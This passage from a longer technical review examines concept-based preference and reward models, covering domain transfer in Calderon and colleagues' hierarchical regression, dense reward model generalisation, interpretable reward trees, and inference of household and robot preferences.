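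Calderon and colleagues used half of each domain's pairs to find concepts. Gemini-1.5-Pro, a language model, first labelled the requests by subject and task, such as Python or troubleshooting. For each domain, it then read 300 batches of five pairs, usually sharing a subject or task, and proposed ten concepts per batch that might explain the choices. Batches of related pairs should produce concepts broader than a single pair but still specific to the domain. In early trials, the model kept proposing the same general concepts, such as helpfulness, so the researchers put ten of these on a fixed list and, in half the batches, told the model to propose others.

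Merging duplicates left 624 concepts. The 75 found in at least four domains count as shared, and the rest count as specific to the domains where the model found them. The number of specific concepts ranges from 58 for law to 151 for UltraFeedback. Each concept has a definition of what high and low scores mean.

### Scoring the concepts, and checking the scores

Gemini-1.5-Pro also scored the concepts. For each request, it first picked out the relevant ones, and all others got a value of 0. Calderon and colleagues then tried two ways of scoring the relevant concepts.

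In the comparison scheme, the scorer compares the two answers and gives each concept a value of 1 if the first answer shows it more strongly, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and a concept gets 0 if the two results disagree. In the rating scheme, the scorer rates each answer separately from 1 to 7 on each concept, and the concept's value is the first answer's rating minus the second's. If the first answer gets 6 for clarity and the second gets 3, the value is 3, whereas the comparison scheme would give 1 regardless of the size of the difference.

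To check the scorer, six people each compared 40 pairs of answers on ten concepts, making 400 judgements per person. They often disagreed with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scorer's kappa with their majority vote was 0.33. A statistical test found that, 85 per cent of the time, the scorer was at least as close to the other annotators' judgements as an individual annotator was.

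The test supports using the scorer in place of one human annotator. It doesn't show that the scores are any more accurate than that, because people applying the same definitions reached different answers. The 40 pairs would also give only five per domain if they were spread evenly, too few to show whether the scorer is less accurate on a concept in law than in food.

### Shared weights and domain-specific adjustments

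Calderon and colleagues call their model hierarchical multi-domain regression. It is a logistic regression in which the weights for domain d are

β(d) = b + s(d)

Here b is a list of weights common to all domains, and s(d) is a list of adjustments for domain d. A shared concept can have both a common weight and an adjustment. A domain-specific concept has a common weight of 0, so all of its weight is in s(d). For a domain outside the training data, s(d) is unknown, so the model sets it to 0 and predicts from b alone.

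In the earlier example, response A was one point clearer and one point less factual than response B, and weights of 0.5 for clarity and 0.1 for factuality gave it a 0.60 probability of winning. Take these as the common weights, and suppose legal readers add 0.6 to the weight of factuality. The difference in score becomes

0.5 × 1 + (0.1 + 0.6) × (−1) = −0.2

and A's probability falls to 0.45. A model that knows only the common weights would predict the wrong winner. (The adjustment is exaggerated for clarity. In the fitted models, no concept has a total weight above 0.25.)

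The training objective is to minimise

Σ_d [ L_d(b + s(d)) + α·L_d(b) ] + λ_b‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_d ‖s(d)‖₁

where L_d(w) is the logistic loss on domain d's pairs with weights w, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a list of weights. The first term fits each domain with its adjustments. The second, the shared loss, makes b predict every domain's choices without any adjustments, and α, set to one divided by the number of domains, controls how much this counts. The last two terms penalise large weights and push many of them to exactly 0.

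The shared loss matters because different values of b can produce the same predictions. Suppose factuality should have a weight of 0.1 for recipes and 0.7 for law. The model could set b to 0.1 and add 0.6 for law, or set b to 0.7 and subtract 0.6 for recipes. Both versions make the same predictions in those two domains. Their predictions differ in a third domain, where one gives factuality a weight of 0.1 and the other 0.7, which accounts for the difference between 0.60 and 0.45 in the example. Without the shared loss, only the penalties determine which version the model learns, and they lead to 0.1 merely because it is smaller. With the shared loss, the legal choices raise b and the recipe choices lower it, so it ends up between the two values.

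### Predicting a held-out domain

Calderon and colleagues fitted the model to twelve "preference mechanisms", meaning sources of choices: the recorded human choices, nine versions of language-model judges, and two dense reward models, QRM and Skywork. For the in-domain test, they trained the model on 2,800 pairs from all eight domains and used it to predict the choices in 400 other pairs. For the out-of-domain test, they trained it on 2,450 pairs from seven domains and used it to predict the choices in the eighth, holding out each domain in turn.

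The table gives accuracy in per cent with the comparison scheme.

| Model | Human choices, in-domain | Human choices, held-out domain | Mean of 12 mechanisms, in-domain | Mean of 12 mechanisms, held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 77.2 |
| Without the shared loss | 65.1 | 62.1 | 78.3 | 75.9 |
| Shared weights only | 62.3 | 62.3 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| Separate weights per domain | 63.6 | – | 77.9 | – |

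The model with only shared weights was equally accurate on human choices whether or not it had trained on the domain, so those weights transferred with no measurable loss, at least among these domains. The full model lost 2.6 points on human choices in a new domain because it could no longer use that domain's adjustments, which include every concept specific to it. Calderon and colleagues did not measure how much of this loss comes from different weights on the shared concepts and how much from concepts that the shared list lacks. Refitting only the 75 shared concepts on the held-out domain would separate the two.

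The shared loss raised held-out accuracy by 0.8 points on human choices and 1.3 points on average. With the rating scheme, these gains shrank to 0.1 and 0.4. With 3,200 test pairs across the eight domains, an accuracy near 63 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, but Calderon and colleagues report no margins of error, so the benefit for human choices is uncertain.

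The average of 77.2 per cent mostly reflects how well the model predicts machine preferences. The mean for the eleven mechanisms other than human choice is 79.6 per cent in-domain and 78.5 per cent in a held-out domain. Language-model judges are easier to predict for at least two reasons. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored the concepts, and it probably interprets words like "helpfulness" much as other language models do. Calderon and colleagues also removed the pairs on which a judge's choice changed when the order of the answers was swapped, and these are likely to be the hardest pairs to predict.

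The next table breaks down the results for human choices. The last column gives the accuracy of Gemini-1.5-Pro, the model that scored the concepts, when Calderon and colleagues asked it directly which answer was better.

| Domain | Comparison scheme, in-domain | Comparison scheme, held out | Rating scheme, in-domain | Rating scheme, held out | Gemini-1.5-Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 63.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 63.0 |
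| Software | 70.8 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 67.1 |
| Law | 62.3 | 61.0 | 71.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| Food | 61.2 | 59.1 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Travel | 66.1 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 59.3 |
| Books and films | 67.1 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| PKU (safety) | 61.0 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| Mean | 65.5 | 62.9 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

It is hard to tell which domains are difficult to transfer to, because the results differ between the two schemes. Accuracy on books and films fell by 6.7 points with comparisons and 2.0 with ratings, while accuracy on food fell by 2.1 points with comparisons and 6.2 with ratings. Each domain has only 400 pairs, so the standard error of a single figure is about 2.4 points, and some of these differences are probably due to chance. The scheme still matters for safety, where the rating model's accuracy of 52.7 per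 cent is barely better than guessing.

### Comparison with judges that had no training pairs

A developer could do slightly better than the held-out accuracy of 62.9 per cent without fitting any weights. When simply asked for a verdict on the same pairs, Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o each scored 64.0 per cent, and Gemini-1.5-Flash, a smaller model, scored 64.6. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 62.8. In the table above, the comparison scheme's held-out weights beat Gemini-1.5-Pro's own verdicts on general questions and travel but lost to them in the other six domains. The rating scheme beat those verdicts in four of the eight domains, but its average of 63.3 per cent was still below Gemini-1.5-Pro's 64.0.

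These margins are about a point, and the concept-based model shows how it reached each prediction, so some developers might accept the loss. But it also costs more to run, because the scorer has to read long lists of definitions, with up to 20 concepts in each call for the comparison scheme, while the judge only has to pick an answer. Current language models are much stronger than those in the experiment and would probably improve both the judge and the scorer, but we can't tell from the 2025 figures which would gain more.

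The concept-based model did better when its weights were fitted to choices from the domain itself. It scored 65.5 and 66.0 per cent, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the same data (65.8) and a vote of eight Gemini-1.5-Flash judges that had each seen ten worked examples (66.0). Fitted weights therefore helped most when the developer already had preference data from the target domain.

### Conditions that made the test easier

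Calderon and colleagues learned the weights without data from the held-out domain, but they had already used pairs from that domain to discover the concepts. They describe a single round of concept discovery, which used 400 pairs from every domain. These were different from the test pairs, so the model had not seen the choices it had to predict. But a developer entering a new domain would not have pairs from it to help choose and define concepts.

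The advantage was probably small for the held-out predictions, which use only shared concepts. A concept had to appear in four domains to count as shared, so few shared concepts would depend on any single domain. In a preliminary trial, Calderon and colleagues also replaced the human choices with those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and found mostly the same concepts. They suggest that the model proposing the concepts relies more on the request and the answers than on which answer won. Repeating the discovery without the held-out domain would show how large the advantage was.

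The similarity of the domains may have helped more. Six of the eight use forum votes filtered by the same rules, and five of those come from Reddit. When food is held out, the model has still trained on four other sets of Reddit discussions, so the subject is new but the voters use the same website and share many habits, such as a taste for confident answers. UltraFeedback and PKU test a larger change, because both the subject and the source of the choices differ from most of the training data. In the held-out test, the comparison scheme lost 3.7 points on UltraFeedback and 0.5 on PKU, where it started from only 61.0 per cent.

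### How dense reward models do on unfamiliar data

Concept-based models might still transfer better than dense ones, even if neither transfers well. Calderon and colleagues didn't test this. They fine-tuned six dense models, including Llama-3.1-8B, but tested them only on the domains used in training. Their held-out comparison included only versions of the concept regression.

The reward models QRM and Skywork, which other developers had trained on other data, were right on 57.7 and 58.3 per cent of the human choices, respectively. In the six forum domains, they averaged 54 and 55 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the concept-based model's held-out predictions. But the concept-based model had trained on votes from the other forum domains, which gave it information about forum voters that the reward models may have lacked. A fair comparison would require training a dense model on the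 same seven domains.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, provide a better measure of how much dense models lose outside their training dataset. They mainly study training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. As a reference point, they also trained dense 8-billion-parameter reward models on the true labels of one dataset and tested them on others. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three helpfulness datasets, with in-domain figures on the diagonal.

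| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 (%) | Tested on Anthropic Helpful (%) | Tested on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

On average, a model trained on another dataset was about 8 points less accurate than one trained on the test dataset. The loss ranged from under 4 points to nearly 12. The average loss was 5.2 points across all of Le and colleagues' experiments, which also used a second language model and three datasets about harmlessness. The losses on harmlessness were therefore much smaller, around 2 points.

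Calderon and colleagues' concept-based model lost 2.6 points. Guessing gets 50 per cent, so it is fairer to compare how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept. The concept-based model kept 12.9 of 15.5 points, or 83 per cent, and the Llama models in the table kept 18.3 of 26.4, or 69 per cent. This favours concepts, but other differences could easily account for it. The concept-based model trained on seven domains, while each Llama model trained on one dataset. Le and colleagues' datasets also differ from each other in more ways than Calderon and colleagues' domains do. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels come from several people's graded ratings in one dataset, simple human choices in another and GPT-4 in the third. Le and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these differences causes the loss.

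Better in-domain performance did not guarantee better transfer. When both were trained on HelpSteer3's true labels, Qwen3-8B beat the smaller Qwen3-1.7B by 3.5 points on HelpSteer3 but scored a point lower on Anthropic Helpful. The larger model may have learned more patterns specific to HelpSteer3.

Le and colleagues' remedy keeps the network's internal features close to their state before preference training. For models trained on a weaker model's labels, it cut the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The shortfall is the gap from a model trained on each dataset's true labels. Dense models can therefore improve at transfer without named concepts, though most of the shortfall remained.

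### A change of domain and a change of wording

Dense models also differ among themselves. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds trained on the same data from the same language models. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state, as described earlier. An implicit one uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer:

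r = β ln( π(answer | request) / π_ref(answer | request) )

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models on UltraFeedback, using six language models. The explicit models usually ranked paraphrased or translated UltraFeedback answers more accurately, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues explain the first result by showing that implicit models depend more on the exact words of an answer. A test that changes only the wording can therefore favour a different model from a test that changes the domain. It would be a mistake to use the results of one test as evidence about the other, or to treat one kind of dense model as representative of both.

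Reward models can fail even in familiar domains. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote requests that each ask for something different and have exactly one appropriate answer among several candidates. The 1,097 test items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The best of 24 reward models picked the appropriate answer only 49.27 per cent of the time. Chat and writing are ordinary material for a reward model, so the difficulty comes from changes in what the user wants from one request to the next. A concept-based model with one fixed list of weights would have the same problem.

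A lower score on a new benchmark can also reflect a harder format. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Most of the requests were new, but models also had to pick one good answer out of four instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 per cent. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much scores fall because the requests are unfamiliar.

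A single reward model can be much better in some domains than in others. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model predicted people's choices correctly on 71 per cent of mathematics pairs and 57 per cent of coding pairs, while a proprietary one scored 88 and 74 per cent. The samples are small, with 120 pairs for mathematics and 195 for coding, and the figures do not show whether either domain was new to the models. Still, a low score in one domain is weak evidence of failed transfer, because the domain may simply be harder. Law was harder for Calderon and colleagues' model, which matched GPT-4o's verdicts only 64 per cent of the time there, compared with 79 per cent across all domains. Training on legal pairs made no difference, so failed transfer was not the cause.

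### Which concepts mattered, and where

Calderon and colleagues describe a concept's importance by its lift, the percentage by which a predicted probability rises when the concept's value increases by one. For a typical pair, the lift is about 50 times the weight, so a weight of 0.1 gives a lift of about 5 per cent, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525. Because the weight is the sum of a shared part and a domain-specific part, the lift can be split in the same way.

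Among the shared concepts, depth of knowledge, confidence, expertise, clarity and authority had the largest effects on human choices. Accuracy and factuality were among GPT-4o's leading concepts but had no weight in predicting human choices. Calderon and colleagues suggest that Reddit voters reward answers that sound expert because they can't easily check the facts. But if expert-sounding answers also tend to be accurate, the penalty on weights may have shifted all of accuracy's weight to expertise. Under the first explanation, the weights would predict poorly for readers who can check facts, while under the second they would predict poorly wherever expert-sounding answers are often wrong.

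In most domains, many of the top concepts were specific to that domain. For human choices about law, the top ten included avoiding self-promotion and respecting professional boundaries. For food, they included suggesting changes to a recipe, and for software, awareness of which version the user has. These concepts all have a weight of 0 when their domain is held out. A model trained on the other seven domains therefore cannot account for legal readers' dislike of answers that advertise a law firm, even though the full list of concepts includes avoiding self-promotion.

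The number of concepts in such a list depends partly on the penalty the developer chooses, so a short list may reflect a strict penalty rather than simple preferences. In one test on human choices, Calderon and colleagues raised the penalty on shared weights in steps, and the number of shared concepts with nonzero weight fell from 52 to 6. They report that the leading concepts stayed roughly the same.

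### Using the weights to guide answers and settle ties

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether the concepts with large weights influence a judge. They took the top four concepts for each judge and domain, told a language model to consider them while answering 400 new requests, and had the judge compare these answers with ordinary ones. As a control, they repeated this with four random concepts from the same domain.

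With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, Gemini-1.5-Pro preferred answers guided by its own top concepts 86 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. It preferred answers guided by random concepts 65 per cent of the time, so even random guidance helped. Across three judges and two writers, win rates were 10 to 21 points higher with the top concepts than with random ones. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone, because the experiment changed the answers and observed the effect. But no people compared the answers, so the higher win rates could come from real improvements or from exploiting the judges' biases.

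The other application uses human weights to correct a judge. Language-model judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places, and Gemini-1.5-Flash did so on 21 per cent of pairs. Calderon and colleagues treated these pairs as ties and asked the judge which answer better satisfied four chosen concepts. On the tied pairs, this raised agreement with human choices by 1.8 points with random concepts, 2.2 with the judge's own top concepts, and 2.9 with people's top concepts. Concepts that people weight much more heavily than the judge does raised it the most, by 5.2 points.

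Only a fifth of the pairs were ties, so a gain of 5.2 points on those pairs is about 1.1 points overall. Part of such a gain can also come from asking again. On ties left by a version of Gemini-1.5-Flash that reasoned step by step, asking the plain version without any concepts added 6.2 points, more than the 5.7 points from people's top concepts. The concepts that separated people from the judge added the most, 7.8 points.

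Both applications support the claim that the weights identify influential concepts. But because they used weights fitted on all eight domains, they don't test whether those concepts would work in a domain with no choices to learn from.

### One list for every topic?

Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that each domain needs some concepts of its own. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, where the same 21 categories account for more than 89 per cent of people's preferences on every kind of topic.

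They started with 18,319 English comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a single request and a clear winner. GPT-4o read each comparison and suggested reasons for the choice, which produced 4,469 different preferences. It then grouped these into 230 categories, and the team kept the 21 that applied to at least 1 per cent of the comparisons. A comparison can fall under several categories, and most fall under two. Clarity applies to 48 per cent of comparisons, thoroughness to 39, accuracy to 29, and conciseness and relevance to 15 each. The least common are humour, at 1.4 per cent, and efficiency, at 1.1.

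The 89 per cent figure is the share of GPT-4o's suggested reasons that fit into the 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe it as a share of the 4,469 different preferences, but their category counts add up to only 2,752, or 62 per cent. The higher figure presumably counts a reason each time it occurs. Neither figure measures how many choices the categories would predict. The team did not fit weights to the categories or test them on new choices.

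Fifty people checked the reasons. Each saw 20 comparisons, learned which answer had won, and ticked any reasons that seemed to explain the result. They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70 per cent of the time and "other reasons" 8 per cent of the time. The reasons are therefore plausible to people who already know the winner, which is a lower standard than predicting the winner.

How often each category came up as a reason varied greatly by topic. In comparisons about computer science and AI, humour and engagement almost never came up. In the arts and humanities, humour, engagement, innovation and diversity of viewpoints came up more often than average, while accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness came up less often. The meaning of a category could also vary by topic. In computer science, conciseness often referred to short code, not just short explanations. These percentages fit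 Calderon and colleagues' finding that a common list of concepts needs different weights in different domains. They are not concept weights, though, since a reason can come up often merely because the answers often differ in that respect.

The two studies' findings on domain-specific concepts conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted concepts differently. Agriculture and food together make up only 0.55 per cent of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. Even if a concept such as suggesting changes to a recipe determined the preference in all of them, Vodrahalli and colleagues would have dropped it for falling below their 1 per cent threshold. Calderon and colleagues could find such a concept because they searched each domain separately and gave food as many pairs as any other domain. A list that covers nearly all the reasons for preferences in a large mixed dataset may still lack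 the concept that matters most in a small domain, and a developer would have to look at choices or answers from that domain to notice the gap.

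## Do preferences stated as concepts survive a change of scene or task?

The tests on held-out text domains changed the subject of the answers, but the answers were always text. For robots, the surroundings change too. Without concepts, a robot's preference model relies on pixels, positions or sensor readings. The robot may learn that a person's mug belongs at a certain position on the counter, but it can't use that position in another kitchen. It could still apply the rule "mugs go next to the kettle" there, if it can recognise a mug and a kettle.

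### Reward functions built as decision trees

Before language models could describe a scene, a readable reward function needed inputs that a program could measure, such as speed or distance to a goal. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) arranges such measurements in a decision tree. A person watches two recordings of a simulated agent and says which is better. The tree uses yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is close to its goal, to sort each moment of a recording into an end point called a leaf. Each leaf has a fixed reward, and a recording's score is the sum of the rewards of its moments. This is another weighted sum, with the time spent in each leaf replacing the concept scores.

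The algorithm has to work out these rewards from choices between whole recordings. It first finds an overall score g for each recording that fits the choices, and divides this score evenly over the recording's T moments. A leaf's reward is the average over all the moments that fall in it:

r(leaf) = Σᵢ nᵢ·(gᵢ/Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of moments that recording i spends in the leaf. Suppose two drives last ten seconds each. The preferred drive has a score of 10, or 1 per second, and the other has a score of 0. If the preferred drive spent eight seconds near the goal and the other spent two, the leaf for being near the goal gets a reward of (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8. The leaf for being anywhere else gets 0.2.

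The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm tries splitting it on every measurement, at every threshold that occurs in the data, and keeps the split that best separates moments in high-scoring recordings from moments in low-scoring ones. It repeats this on the new leaves, then removes splits that improve the fit too little to justify a larger tree.

Bewley and Lecue collected choices from 62 people on four simulated tasks. Agents trained on trees fitted to these choices balanced a pendulum and landed a spacecraft almost as well as agents trained on choices generated from the tasks' own scoring formulas. On the other two tasks, a maze and a car that had to reach a goal, the agents learned the wrong behaviour.

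### When a readable feature gives the wrong reason

The car's tree showed what had gone wrong. Its first splits sensibly gave the highest reward for being very close to the goal. Lower splits penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the car's starting line and rewarded facing away from the goal. Every car had started in the corridor facing right, so goals straight ahead were the easiest to reach, and most successful drives had stayed in the corridor. Since every moment of a successful drive gets equal credit, staying in the corridor earned credit too. An agent trained on this tree sometimes drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

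Causal confusion is the mistake of rewarding something that merely accompanied success. A feature can be readable and accurately measured and still be a poor basis for transfer. For example, distance to the goal and position on the map are both easy to understand, and a program can measure either one exactly in any scene, but if the goals move, only distance stays connected to what people wanted.

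In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) reported that an improved method was broadly competitive with neural networks on more complex tasks. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) then applied reward trees to a simulated fast jet in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After consulting engineers, they wrote 30 features, including altitude, roll angle and distance to another aircraft. They used the same list for three tasks: joining another jet's flight path, chasing a jet that moved erratically, and approaching a runway. Each task got its own tree, so the thresholds and rewards did not carry over.

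For each task, the researchers used a hand-written formula instead of pilots to make up to 1,000 choices between flights. The formula used only features from the list, so the list was certain to include every feature that mattered. The researchers measured how far an agent using the learned reward fell short of one using the formula directly, on a scale where 1 is as bad as flying at random. The median shortfalls on the three tasks were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 for trees and 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 for neural networks.

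The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It correctly gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50, which the formula penalised heavily. An inspector could trace this low reward to 49 comparisons, in all of which the formula had preferred the flight that avoided the low-altitude leaf. The formula also favoured staying at a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the shortest distance in any of the tree's tests was 43.3. The tree also used several features that were not in the formula. Even so, the agent using the tree did slightly better than one using the formula itself, so its performance did not reveal that a trainee pilot who read the tree would learn the wrong distance.

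With real pilots, the list of features might also be incomplete. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people add a missing feature by correcting the robot in words, then uses their demonstrations to set the weights.

### Inferring a concept from a change in behaviour

People rarely mention everything in a scene that matters to them. Someone who tells a robot to throw away a can may not think to add that it should stay away from electronics. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to infer such unstated preferences from changes in the person's behavior.

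They built on an earlier method, language-guided abstraction. A language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and picks the ones relevant to the task. A program blanks out the rest of the camera image, and the robot uses what remains to learn to imitate the person. For "throw away the can", only the can and the bin might remain. A drill on the floor would be blanked out, so the robot could not learn to walk around it.

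The new method looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the person acted differently even though the scenes looked the same after blanking. For example, the person may steer the robot straight across a shirt but around a drill. GPT-4 receives the instruction, a description of each scene and the fact that the behaviour changed, but not how. It proposes preferences that could explain the change and gives each a probability. If one is clearly the most likely, the system adopts it. Otherwise, the robot asks the person. GPT-4 then picks the relevant objects again using this preference, and this time the drill stays in the image.

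The inferred preference determines which objects the robot can see, and the robot learns how to treat them by imitation. The resulting system never scores options, so it isn't a preference model in the strict sense.

In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested nine preferences, such as avoiding hot objects, with 20 demonstrations for each. The test scenes included variations absent from training, such as ripe tomatoes of a different shade. Robots that used the inferred preference tended to succeed more often than those that used the instruction alone or the full image, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine. The simulator labelled every object correctly, which a camera could not do.

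In a 12-person study, participants found describing a preference much less effortful and frustrating than editing the list of relevant objects. Robots trained with these descriptions also did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess.

Peng and colleagues then tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot. In the demonstrations, a person steered it across a shirt and around a drill. In new scenes, it walked across a pair of trousers and avoided a laptop, although no laptop had appeared in training. Most of the failures came from the software that described the objects.

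The laptop result shows that a concept can extend a preference to an object that looks quite different, but not that the robot had the right concept. A preference for avoiding hard objects would also have led it around the drill and the laptop and across the clothes. A hammer on the floor would distinguish the two explanations, because it is hard but not electronic. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes the general problem, that many reward functions can explain the same demonstration, and addresses it by combining demonstrations with instructions that indicate which parts of the scene are relevant.

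### Household preferences from three demonstrations

In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference on a much larger scale. They have since revised their results with 2026 models. Their benchmark has 290 preferences in simulated homes and other buildings. Of these, 75 concern how to carry out an action, such as how full to fill a cup; 135 mainly concern where things go, such as whether fruit belongs on the table or in the fridge; and 80 concern the order of tasks, such as cleaning after cooking. The main experiments used the placement and ordering preferences.

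Each of the 5,000 test cases starts with three demonstrations of a simulated person's behaviour, not labelled with the preference they show. The model then gets a short instruction in a new scene. It picks the relevant preference from a supplied list and plans a sequence of actions. In one case, the person puts oranges, apples and other fruit on a bed, and a DVD and a pen on a table. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. The correct plan puts only the grape and the banana on the bed, but Llama-3-8B put the pencil there too.

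The researchers supplied the concepts, so the models did not have to discover them. The preferences are also rules without weights, so the benchmark cannot show how someone would trade, for example, tidiness against speed.

Xu and colleagues measured planning errors by counting the actions that someone would have to add, remove or replace to get the correct plan. Correct plans had about 16 actions for placement and 36 for ordering.

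| Preference and model | Plan directly | Infer the preference first | Correct preference given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement, Gemini-3.1-Pro (video) | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Placement, GPT-5.5 (text) | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Ordering, Gemini-3.1-Pro (video) | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| Ordering, GPT-5.5 (text) | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

When the models had the correct preference, they made almost no placement errors, so nearly all their placement errors came from inferring the wrong preference. On ordering, they still made about ten errors per plan even with the correct preference, so planning itself was difficult.

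Most of the improvement came from prompting the model to look for a preference, and the rest came from having it state the preference in words. When Gemini had to work out the preference but write only the plan, its error fell from 8.72 to 4.56 on placement and from 24.51 to 15.73 on ordering. In the same comparison, writing the preference down first reduced the error further, to 4.28 and 12.10.

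### The same room and a new room

Xu and colleagues tested transfer by comparing two kinds of cases. In one, the demonstrations and the test shared a room and its objects; in the other, they shared only the preference. The table shows how often each model named the correct preference.

| Model | Input | Placement, same room (%) | Placement, new room (%) | Ordering, same room (%) | Ordering, new room (%) |
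|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 95.01 | 92.48 | 86.90 | 78.01 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Text | 95.18 | 91.28 | 86.42 | 76.48 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Video | 65.89 | 63.28 | 68.21 | 52.10 |
| EILEV | Video | 46.93 | 38.33 | 37.53 | 32.69 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 33.25 | 36.87 | 33.12 | 24.85 |

The ordering results test transfer better, because models could often guess the placement preferences. Without demonstrations, GPT-5.5 correctly identified 82 per cent of the placement preferences in new rooms, but only 19 per cent of the ordering preferences.

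On ordering, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell 8.9 points in a new room and Gemini's fell 16.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that a preference put into words no longer depends on the look of a room, while the video models partly tied it to the room where they saw it. However, EILEV, a small model built for first-person video, lost only 4.8 points. It was less accurate to begin with, so proportional losses are a fairer comparison. The text models lost 10 to 12 per cent of their same-room accuracy, EILEV lost 13 per cent, and the other two video models lost about a quarter. On placement, Gemini and GPT-5.5 lost almost the same number of points.

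### Separating concepts from the problem of seeing

The text models received an exact description of each scene and a log of every action, such as "pick up apple" and "place apple on bed". A video model has to recognise the apple, the bed and the action before it can infer a preference, and all three may look different in a new room. The smaller loss with text could therefore be due entirely to the absence of recognition errors. The text and video models may also differ in how well they reason, since they were not the same models.

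Every model in the comparison also chose its preference from a supplied list of preferences stated in words, so the results compare two kinds of evidence about a preference rather than preferences with and without concepts. They suggest that transfer is easier when someone has already named the objects and actions correctly. In a concept-based preference model, the concept scorer must do this naming.

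A better experiment would use one model throughout. GPT-5.5 accepts video, so it could attempt the same cases from the video, from its own written description of the video, and from the exact log. The description would put the events into words but still contain the model's recognition errors. If performance dropped much less in a new room with the description than with the video, putting the events into words would be helping. If the drop shrank only with the exact log, the main problem would be recognition.

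Xu and colleagues compared planning with and without a written preference, but they reported the effect of changing rooms only for naming the preference. Testing whether writing the preference down reduces the planning errors added by changing rooms would require comparing the model's plans for each input with and without the written preference, in both the same room and a new one.

### From a stated preference to a robot's movements

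The plans in this benchmark are lists of named actions, which a robot would still have to carry out. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated robot arm directly from camera images. The models receive both the task and the preference in words, so they do not have to infer what the person wants. The 37 preferences include turning a mug's handle outward and keeping away from a particular object. LIBERO-PeRM scores them separately from whether the robot completes the task.

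Current models struggled to follow these preferences without training on examples. They could learn a preference from demonstrations but still had difficulty applying it to new layouts and tasks. Since the models had the preference in words, their difficulty was in turning it into movement.

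## Do concepts help to learn and correct one person's preferences?

Adapting a preference model to a new person is the same kind of transfer problem as adapting it to a new domain. A developer can keep the concept set and the concept scorer, and learn only the weights from that person's choices. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help without being asked, gives some reason to expect this to work. Its participants often cared about the same broad properties but differed in which direction they preferred.

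The main difficulty is that one person provides little data. A person may make 20 choices before losing patience, while a dense preference model can have 4,096 weights. Many different settings of those weights will reproduce all 20 choices but predict different next choices. A model built on ten concepts has only ten weights to learn, and the person can read them and object to any that seem wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested both advantages in experiments with about 900 people.

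### Finding concepts without anyone's choices

Their method, weights to words, starts from a collection of options, such as 100 films. It uses no recorded choices to find the concepts.

1. **Sampling.** The method draws 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. **Eliciting reasons.** A language model, Qwen3-32B, gives five reasons why someone might choose each option over the other. The prompt asks for general tastes, such as a liking for slow-building tension, and forbids naming the films.
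3. **Condensing.** The same model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and turns these into a short list of concepts. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
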